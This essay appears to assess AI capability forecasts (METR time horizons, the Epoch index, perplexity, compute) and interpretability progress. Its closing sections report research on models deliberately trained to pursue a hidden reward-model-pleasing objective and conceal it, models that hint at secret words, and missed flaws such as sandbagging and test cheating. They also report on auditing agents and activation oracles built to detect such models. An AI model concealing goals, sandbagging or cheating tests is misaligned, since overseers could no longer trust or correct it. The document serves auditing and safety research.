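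### From 16 hours to a month or a year

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait until a model reaches a target is

doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon).

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. From 16 hours, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours (10.4 times as long) and 7.0 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours (125 times as long). The 80% horizon is about four hours on the chart that Naam reproduces, so each target takes two more doublings at that reliability. METR finds that the two horizons grow at very similar rates, so the table uses the same doubling times for both.

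| Doubling time | Month-long tasks, 50% | Month-long tasks, 80% | Year-long tasks, 50% | Year-long tasks, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 122 days | May 2027 | January 2028 | July 2028 | March 2029 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | February 2029 | December 2029 | January 2031 |

These projections start from mid-March 2026. Because 16 hours is a lower bound, the 50% dates could all be too late. If the true figure was 32 hours, each date would be one doubling time earlier.

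Amodei's definition requires tasks lasting "hours, days or weeks". A 40-hour working week is only 1.3 doublings from 16 hours, and at 50% reliability the trend reaches it between July and November 2026 at all three rates. The trend may therefore have already reached Amodei's threshold for autonomy, or may take until 2029, depending on how many weeks he means and how often the model has to succeed.

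Even an 80% success rate would be poor for an employee working unsupervised. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% standard does not address reliability at all, which he considers the main problem with these systems. The logistic curve can be used to estimate how much a higher standard shortens the horizon. For Mythos Preview, with horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80%, *β* is about 1, and the 95% horizon would be around 50 minutes. That is 4.2 doublings below the 50% horizon, or 17 months of growth at the middle rate. METR does not publish horizons at 99%, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

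### Problems at the top of the scale

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the enlarged set was nearly saturated by then. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

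Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at the middle rate. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. A model sometimes finds a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task as intended, and METR's reviewers have to decide whether to count the attempt. When the curve is shallow, their decisions can change the estimated horizon a lot. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the old set of tasks. Those figures imply a *β*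 of about 0.58. If reviewers reclassified enough successes to lower the model's success rate at its old 50% horizon to 40%, and the slope stayed the same, the new horizon would be half as long.

Multiplying a task's length by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

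The leading models crossed that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 reached about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 reached about 40 minutes. Part of the rapid growth in those years therefore reflects the scale rather than the models. But the scale doesn't explain the later growth. Lee's figures rise from 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later, a doubling every three months, though that rate depends on the noisy last point.

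### Software tasks and ordinary work

The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, with less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field in which models' horizons are a hundredth as long as on the original tasks is 6.6 doublings behind, or more than two years at the middle rate.

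The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the chart almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real ones: a program can score every answer, no task involves other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also thinks the sample of people used to set the human times was too small and unrepresentative. The chart does show that models that once managed only tasks that take people minutes now complete some that take hours, so Witkin goes too far in saying that it is hard to name anything of substance it shows. But models could improve steadily on tidy tasks and much more slowly on other work.

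METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long an expert takes, because its testers come to each task without background, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Naam reports estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would delay every date in the table by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the middle rate.

The best check on these projections comes from work inside AI companies. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on research tasks estimated to take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

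A logistic curve through the middle of those two bands gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This very rough calculation implies that the horizon doubles every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, though the horizons themselves are far shorter. At that pace, OpenAI's agents would reach month-long tasks in about May 2029, two years later than the middle estimate from METR's data.

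On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam also gets about 16 minutes, using OpenAI's full breakdown and correcting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. Success on long research tasks thus improved quickly, but models still succeed dependably only on short ones. Progress in dependability matters more for meeting a definition of powerful AI that requires a model to finish work alone.

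Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe models' capabilities in AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In November METR added harder and less tidy tasks. Newsroom America reports that some of them would take people far longer than any in the original set and that others call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned whether AI benchmarks are relevant to real use, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

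### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is less affected by the flaws of any one test, and it covers recent models that METR's older tasks can no longer separate. Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. It estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

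A point on this index has no meaning in human terms, so nobody can say which score would match a Nobel Prize winner. Forecasters therefore convert scores into time horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 130 days, very close to METR's figure since 2023. This agreement supports the estimated pace, but the rule comes from the models in METR's own sample, so the converted horizons share the limits of METR's tasks. Naam found that for current models the conversion gives an 80% horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's records do.

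Anthropic's internal version of the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an Indian Express report on METR's investigation of the company. If a doubling that used to take 122 days now takes 64, going from 16 hours to a working year would take 15 months instead of 28.

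That is a large change to base on one company's private index. METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam argues that in the public record a good part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with the leaders. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were level on Epoch's index in November. But METR attributes the acceleration to models that Anthropic has not released, so a tie between public models doesn't settle how much of it was catching up.

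### How well OpenAI's models predict text

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and published in November 2026, gives a different kind of trend. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Log-perplexity measures how badly it does on text it has not seen:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ,

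where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (a geometric mean), and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

OpenAI measures this on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation.

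The perplexity series would have been a poor guide to capabilities for most of the period it covers. Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. METR's time-horizon estimates for the same two models rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Most of that improvement came from later training and from models reasoning before they answer, and perplexity captures neither. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness. He adds that perplexity cannot fall to zero because text is never fully predictable, and that nobody knows where the floor is. Near the floor, small improvements in perplexity would correspond to large gains in ability.

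Some of the recent drop may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz mentions that the company changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape was an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubted that it was. Microsoft's head of AI objected that scores from different companies are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

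The series supports the claim that progress in basic training resumed strongly in 2026. This matters for extrapolation because gains from reasoning alone might have run out. But the series doesn't give a date for powerful AI, because no one predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and no one knows what score Amodei's definition would require.

### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

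The strongest evidence on the skill part of the definition is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic developed with Claude and released on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof in Lean so that computers could check it.

The next day, two organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Using several independent checking programs, they confirmed that Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis as properly stated, without relying on unproven assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann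 hypothesis* (2026) reported. Alpöge also claims a more general version of the result, but the certificate covers the classical hypothesis.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award it. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. No human yet fully understands the proof, as the Fields medallist James Maynard said in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That affects how useful the proof is to mathematicians, but gives little reason to doubt the computer check.

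Other results have weaker support. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the rest could contain errors. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic had proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. He mentioned no outside check in his one-line notice.

The Riemann proof meets the requirement to prove unsolved theorems about as clearly as any single result could. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, because Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards promising approaches, although he said that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is also limited evidence about fields without a proof checker, as METR's results on judgement suggest.

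The date when models will gain a skill is difficult to project from a trend. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. A count of solved problems would have stayed near zero until then. If other skills arrive the same way, extrapolating from past successes will give little warning.

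### How many copies could run

Computing capacity gives an estimate of the number of copies:

copies = chips × share of chips used for running models × copies per chip.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch's Josh You that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, at the start of 2025. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its computing power to run models rather than to train them or do experiments, which would be about 220,000 chips. Running a million copies of a model at once on those chips would have required each chip to handle between four and five. Running 50 million, the number in Amodei's thought experiment, would have required about 227 per chip.

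A chip can run several copies at once, but how many depends on the size of the model and the speed each copy needs. Suppose, for illustration, that one chip runs ten. OpenAI could then have run 2.2 million copies in early 2025, and would need 23 times as much capacity to run 50 million. It would reach that capacity around the end of 2026 if capacity grew fivefold each year, which Transformer calls ambitious, or in mid-2029 if it only doubled each year.

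With one copy per chip, the same two rates of growth give dates of about mid-2028 and late 2032. The lower target of two million copies is met sooner, in mid-2026 or early 2028, which is consistent with Amodei's estimate of about 2027.

A developer that paused training could use all its chips to run models and roughly double these numbers. But a model good enough to count as powerful AI might be much larger than those of 2025, so each chip could run fewer copies. Amodei's requirement that copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed reduces the number further.

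### Which parts of the definition trends can date

The capacity estimate can give a date, accurate to within a few years, for reaching the required number of copies. METR's method can give a date for autonomy once someone specifies the task length, success rate and kind of work. METR's data on computer use suggest that the same method would work for interfaces, but Amodei's standard of outperforming the most capable humans would need a separate test.

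METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, which may fall short of the minimum of ten times human speed that Amodei estimated in 2024. METR doesn't report exact times because they vary so much with the provider and setup, so there is no speed trend to extrapolate.

Nobody can project a date for skill this way, so a projected date for autonomy or for the number of copies is only the earliest date that powerful AI could arrive. If models can reliably do month-long software projects in January 2028, powerful AI could arrive then, or it could arrive later because models still lack some other skill, such as writing a good novel.

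## How much of a model researchers can explain

Interpretability has no equivalent of METR's time horizon, a measure that researchers have applied in much the same way to one model after another. The closest thing in Amodei's 2025 essay is a pair of numbers, the more than 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model, and the billion or more concepts he thought even a small model may contain. On these figures, researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

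### What a feature count measures

The 30 million features appear to come from a study that Anthropic published in May 2024, eleven weeks after it released the model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the activity of a single layer, halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Each autoencoder approximates a recording of that activity, *x*, as

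*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of dictionary entry *i*, *f*ᵢ is how active that entry is, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the average, over many recordings, of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active entries, which pushes most entries to zero, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. A higher *λ* gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. With the value Anthropic chose, fewer than 300 entries on average were active for each token. The loss does not directly measure whether people can interpret the features. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tend to contain interpretable features, but they called the loss an imperfect measure of quality.

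Researchers choose the number of entries in a dictionary before training it. Anthropic's dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, so the number of features found in the same model could rise 32-fold within one study. In the largest dictionary, 65% of entries never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million active features, so Amodei's figure seems to include the inactive ones. Counting only active features lowers the share from 3% to 1.2%.

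Larger dictionaries include features for new concepts, but they also split old concepts into several features. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. Measuring progress by the number of features therefore gives an eleventh San Francisco feature the same weight as the first earthquake feature.

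It can also understate what a dictionary covers. An autoencoder with no entry for New York City could still represent the city by combining its entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

A fairer test of coverage is to look for features for things the model demonstrably knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. That is far above 3% because boroughs are fairly common in text. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, while rare ones often had none. A concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was slightly lower than one divided by the number of working features. By that rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

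Amodei doesn't explain where his own figure of a billion comes from, so the total in the 3% calculation is a guess. The rule at least gives an idea of how much computing a dictionary of that size would take. It would need 85 times as many working features as Anthropic's largest. The computing required grows with the number of entries multiplied by the amount of training data, so if the data has to grow in proportion to the entries, it would take about 7,000 times as much computing to cover one layer of a medium-sized model from 2024.

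### Running a model on its reconstruction

Researchers can also judge an autoencoder by putting its reconstruction back into the model and measuring how much worse the model performs. The model's predictions get worse if the autoencoder has missed something the model relies on. This test doesn't require guessing how many concepts exist.

OpenAI applied sparse autoencoders to GPT-4 in June 2024, 15 months after the model's release. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. They kept a fixed number of the most active entries for each token and set the others to zero, instead of penalising activity. Only 7% of the entries were dead, which left about 15 million working features, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size.

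Earlier studies had reported the share of loss recovered,

(*L*₀ − *L*ᵣ) / (*L*₀ − *L*),

where *L* is the model's normal loss when predicting text, *L*ᵣ is its loss when running on the reconstruction, and *L*₀ is its loss when researchers set the activity at that layer to zero. OpenAI's autoencoder scored 98.2%. But setting the activity to zero ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that it raises the loss from 1 to 10. An autoencoder that recovers 98.2% of the difference leaves the loss at 1.16. That is 16% above normal, although the score looks almost perfect.

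Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss from scratch. It would take 10% of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. The autoencoder therefore loses a good deal of what GPT-4 uses, which is not apparent from the 98.2% figure. The 10% is not the share of GPT-4 that the autoencoder explains, because performance does not rise in proportion to computing power.

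Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee understanding either. An infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every possible pattern of activity perfectly by giving each its own entry, and nobody would learn anything from it. OpenAI's test measures how much the dictionary captures, but a person can follow only as much of that as the labels explain.

Some of OpenAI's other results cast doubt on whether interpretability can keep up simply by using bigger autoencoders. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the autoencoder grew. The error also seemed to level off above zero, possibly because part of the activity is noise with no sparse structure. More encouragingly, the amount of training data needed grew only as the size of the dictionary to the power of about 0.65, which would reduce the 7,000-fold increase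 in compute to about 1,500-fold. The researchers warned that this relationship must eventually break down, since each dictionary entry would otherwise get almost no data to learn from.

### Tracing circuits

An autoencoder on one layer captures which concepts are active there, but not how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for following the whole path. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, produce what they call an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and how strongly each influenced the others. They build it in six steps:

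1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons, the components that process each token's position separately. Each feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of the perceptrons there and in every later layer.
2. They substitute the transcoder for the perceptrons, which gives them a "replacement model".
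3. For the prompt they want to study, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer. They also hold attention, which moves information between positions, exactly as it was in the original. The corrected replacement now produces the same output as the original model.
4. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later one, by multiplying the first feature's activity by the weight of the connection. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
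5. They remove the less influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the behaviour explained by about 20%.
6. They label the remaining features, group similar ones, and suppress or amplify them in the original model to see whether the predicted effects occur.

One example is the made-up name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words. Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position and ends at features for saying "DAG".

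The uncorrected replacement model from step 2 best shows how much the features capture by themselves. For a small research model with 18 layers, it picked the same next token as the original half the time. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or that were easy to predict, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the small model, using 10 million features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million. The error was almost twice as high for Haiku despite three times as many features, roughly as one would expect from OpenAI's results.

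Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct appears in the graph as an error node, which affects other nodes but is itself unexplained. In the small model's graphs, the researchers could account for about 80% of the inputs to the nodes that mattered most. On a stricter score, which rewards complete explanations, the graphs averaged 61%. An older kind of transcoder that treats each layer separately scored only 37%. The researchers found that changing the design helped more than adding features.

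Those scores describe the full graphs, which are too large for anyone to read. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 87%. Cutting it to 55 nodes, the default, lowered the score to 70%, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 58%.

The method fails on some prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features associated with the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention, which the method holds fixed. In another case, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes over the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request. People also use such inputs to get around a model's safeguards, and a transcoder trained on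 ordinary text is bound to handle them poorly.

The labels can be wrong as well. Labels for addition features could be checked unusually strictly, because the researchers could see how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling these features from examples of text, and they expected to do worse with fuzzier subjects such as different kinds of refusal. The replacement model may also reach the right output in a different way from the original model. When the researchers changed a feature in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged in subsequent layers.

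Anthropic estimated in its summary of the work that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Models now often reason through thousands of words before answering. If the effort grew in proportion to length, three hours for 50 words would become 300 hours for 5,000, or nearly two months of full-time work to explain one answer.

The method has improved since then. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that lets outsiders produce attribution graphs for open-weights models, which anyone can download. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode then replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graphs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) explained attention patterns in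 terms of features and added these explanations to the graphs. This addresses the kind of gap that spoiled the multiple-choice example, though fuller graphs also give researchers more to read.

### Models that are easier to read

Circuit tracing tries to untangle a model after training, but OpenAI has also tried training models that are less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights (the numbers that set the strength of connections) to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. There is less to untangle in such a model because a neuron with few connections can take part in only a few computations.

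The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they froze the rest of the model at its average activity. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough for the researchers to describe all of it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, a second registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

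Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and lead the model to make mistakes. When they tested this, the model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Amodei hopes that an internal check will predict failures from a mechanism in this way, but in far larger models and for behaviour much harder to define than closing brackets.

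For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes it more legible but worse at prediction. Making the model larger improves both, but the researchers had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe the models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Even in these small models, each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret by hand, and they had picked three that looked simple.

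A developer is therefore unlikely to build powerful AI this way. The approach might still help researchers explain an ordinary model if they can train a sparse model to mirror it. Gao and colleagues have begun to do this, using "bridges" that translate between the two models' activity at every layer, but their results are preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, which is reasonable but makes the share of all weights a poor measure of progress. A model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 would score 99.9% even if none of its nonzero weights had been explained.

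### What a model is ready to say

Anthropic's latest approach focuses on the part of a model's activity that matters most for deliberate reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding which words a model is ready to output, even if it never does.

For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activity there would affect the activity in the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts:

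*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer),

where *h* is the model's activity. Multiplying the activity at a layer by *J*, and then applying the model's usual last step for turning activity into words, gives a ranked list of what that activity tends to make the model say. The averaging is essential. In a single prompt, a concept might affect the next word for reasons peculiar to that sentence, but an effect that persists across a thousand prompts suggests a general readiness to talk about the concept.

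The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted, but the lens also detected "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the lens doesn't require training a dictionary, and each direction already has a word assigned to it, so nobody has to write labels.

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activity that a small number of these directions can account for. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. Anthropic says the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar.

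This result lets researchers explain only a modest part of a model, but it may still be more useful for safety than a dictionary that covers more. If a model has to reason in the J-space to plan a deception, researchers can monitor the J-space and ignore most of the rest. But a harmful habit that the model had learned well enough to perform automatically might leave no trace there.

The lens is also incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. To learn whether it or any of the other methods can find real flaws, researchers need a different kind of test, in which they already know what is wrong with the model.

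### Whether the results form a trend

The table lists the largest or most recent commercial model in each study, or the models researchers trained for the study. A model's age is the time from its release to the study's publication.

| Date | Method | Model studied | Age of model | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Sparse autoencoder | Claude 3 Sonnet | 11 weeks | Variation in one layer's activity explained | At least 65% |
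| June 2024 | Sparse autoencoder | GPT-4 | 15 months | Computing power needed to train a model with the same loss | 10% of GPT-4's |
| March 2025 | Circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 5 months | Reconstruction error, averaged over layers | 21.7% |
| November 2025 | Weight-sparse training | Small models of Python code | New | Size of circuits compared with ordinary models | About one-sixteenth |
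| July 2026 | Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 9 months | Abilities lost without the J-space | Complex reasoning, but not fluency |

None of these measures has been repeated often or consistently enough to give a growth rate. The first and third rows come closest. The unexplained part was at most 35% in May 2024 and 21.7% ten months later, which would mean it halves about every 15 months. But the first figure covers all the activity at one layer, while the second covers the output of the perceptrons in every layer of a different model. The choice of model alone can make a proportionally larger difference. With the same method, Ameisen and colleagues got an error of 11.5% on their research model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

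Feature counts show no trend either. The largest dictionaries had 34 million entries in May 2024, 16 million in June 2024 and 30 million in March 2025. Over the same period, though, researchers went from listing the concepts in one layer to tracing some of the steps between a prompt and an answer.

The commercial models range in age from 11 weeks to 15 months, with no steady rise or fall. Companies can therefore apply these methods to a commercial model within months of its release, but the ages don't measure how quickly the methods work, because a company can study its own model before releasing it and publish the results much later.

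To measure a growth rate, researchers would have to apply the same test to the leading models of several successive years. The stricter score for attribution graphs, 61% on Anthropic's small research model, is a reasonable candidate because researchers can calculate it for any model with a trained transcoder. They would also have to hold the number of features or the computing budget fixed, since otherwise a rising score might only reflect a bigger transcoder.

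## Tests of interpretability where the right answer is known

When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditors missed something. So researchers use auditing games, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first team knows the right answer, it can count how often the auditors succeed, and compare results with and without an interpretability tool to see how much the tool helps.

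### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the approach in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Developers often train models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. The target did whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, and concealed this.

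The team planted this motive in two stages, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The team first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless biases, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as avoiding telling people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

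To win the auditing game, a team has to find the motive behind all of a model's odd behaviour. Noticing a symptom, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, isn't enough. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams found the motive. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The same people can't play again to narrow the interval because they now know the answer.

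The result is also weak evidence of what interpretability can do on its own. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier rounds of this game depended crucially on access to the model's training data, which contained the invented study. A developer can also search its own training data, but a flaw that arises naturally may not come from any such document.

### Automated auditors

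In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game repeatedly without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, but when the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the agents' findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

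That is about what four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would achieve if someone could always recognise a correct answer (1 − 0.87⁴ = 43%). The researchers pooled answers from many agents, so either the agents repeated one another's mistakes or the pooling step discarded some correct answers.

Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data mattered most for winning. But the sparse autoencoder helped only if the researchers had trained it on the same data as the target model, including the invented documents. The agents failed when they used an autoencoder trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents.

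Two other agents studied the models' behaviour. One wrote tests for a flaw that researchers had described to it, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the flaw from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each target and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person then had to read many suspicious transcripts. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the agents had missed some of the most dangerous flaws, including deliberately poor work on research tasks and cheating on programming tests.

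Anthropic also acknowledges that it developed and tested the investigating agent on the same game. The researchers took precautions, but the 13% and 42% figures may still overstate the agent's ability.

### Activation oracles

An autoencoder gives an auditor a list of features to interpret. An activation oracle answers questions about a model's internal activity in plain English. It is a copy of the model, trained to accept recordings of that activity as part of its prompt. If **v** is a recording and **h** is the oracle's own activity at a placeholder in the prompt, the oracle continues with

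**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v** / ‖**v**‖.

This adds the recording after scaling it to the length of the oracle's own activity, so recordings from different layers have comparable influence.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle had to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words before or after the recorded passage. The researchers then tested it on models with secrets it had never encountered:

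- Twenty models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.
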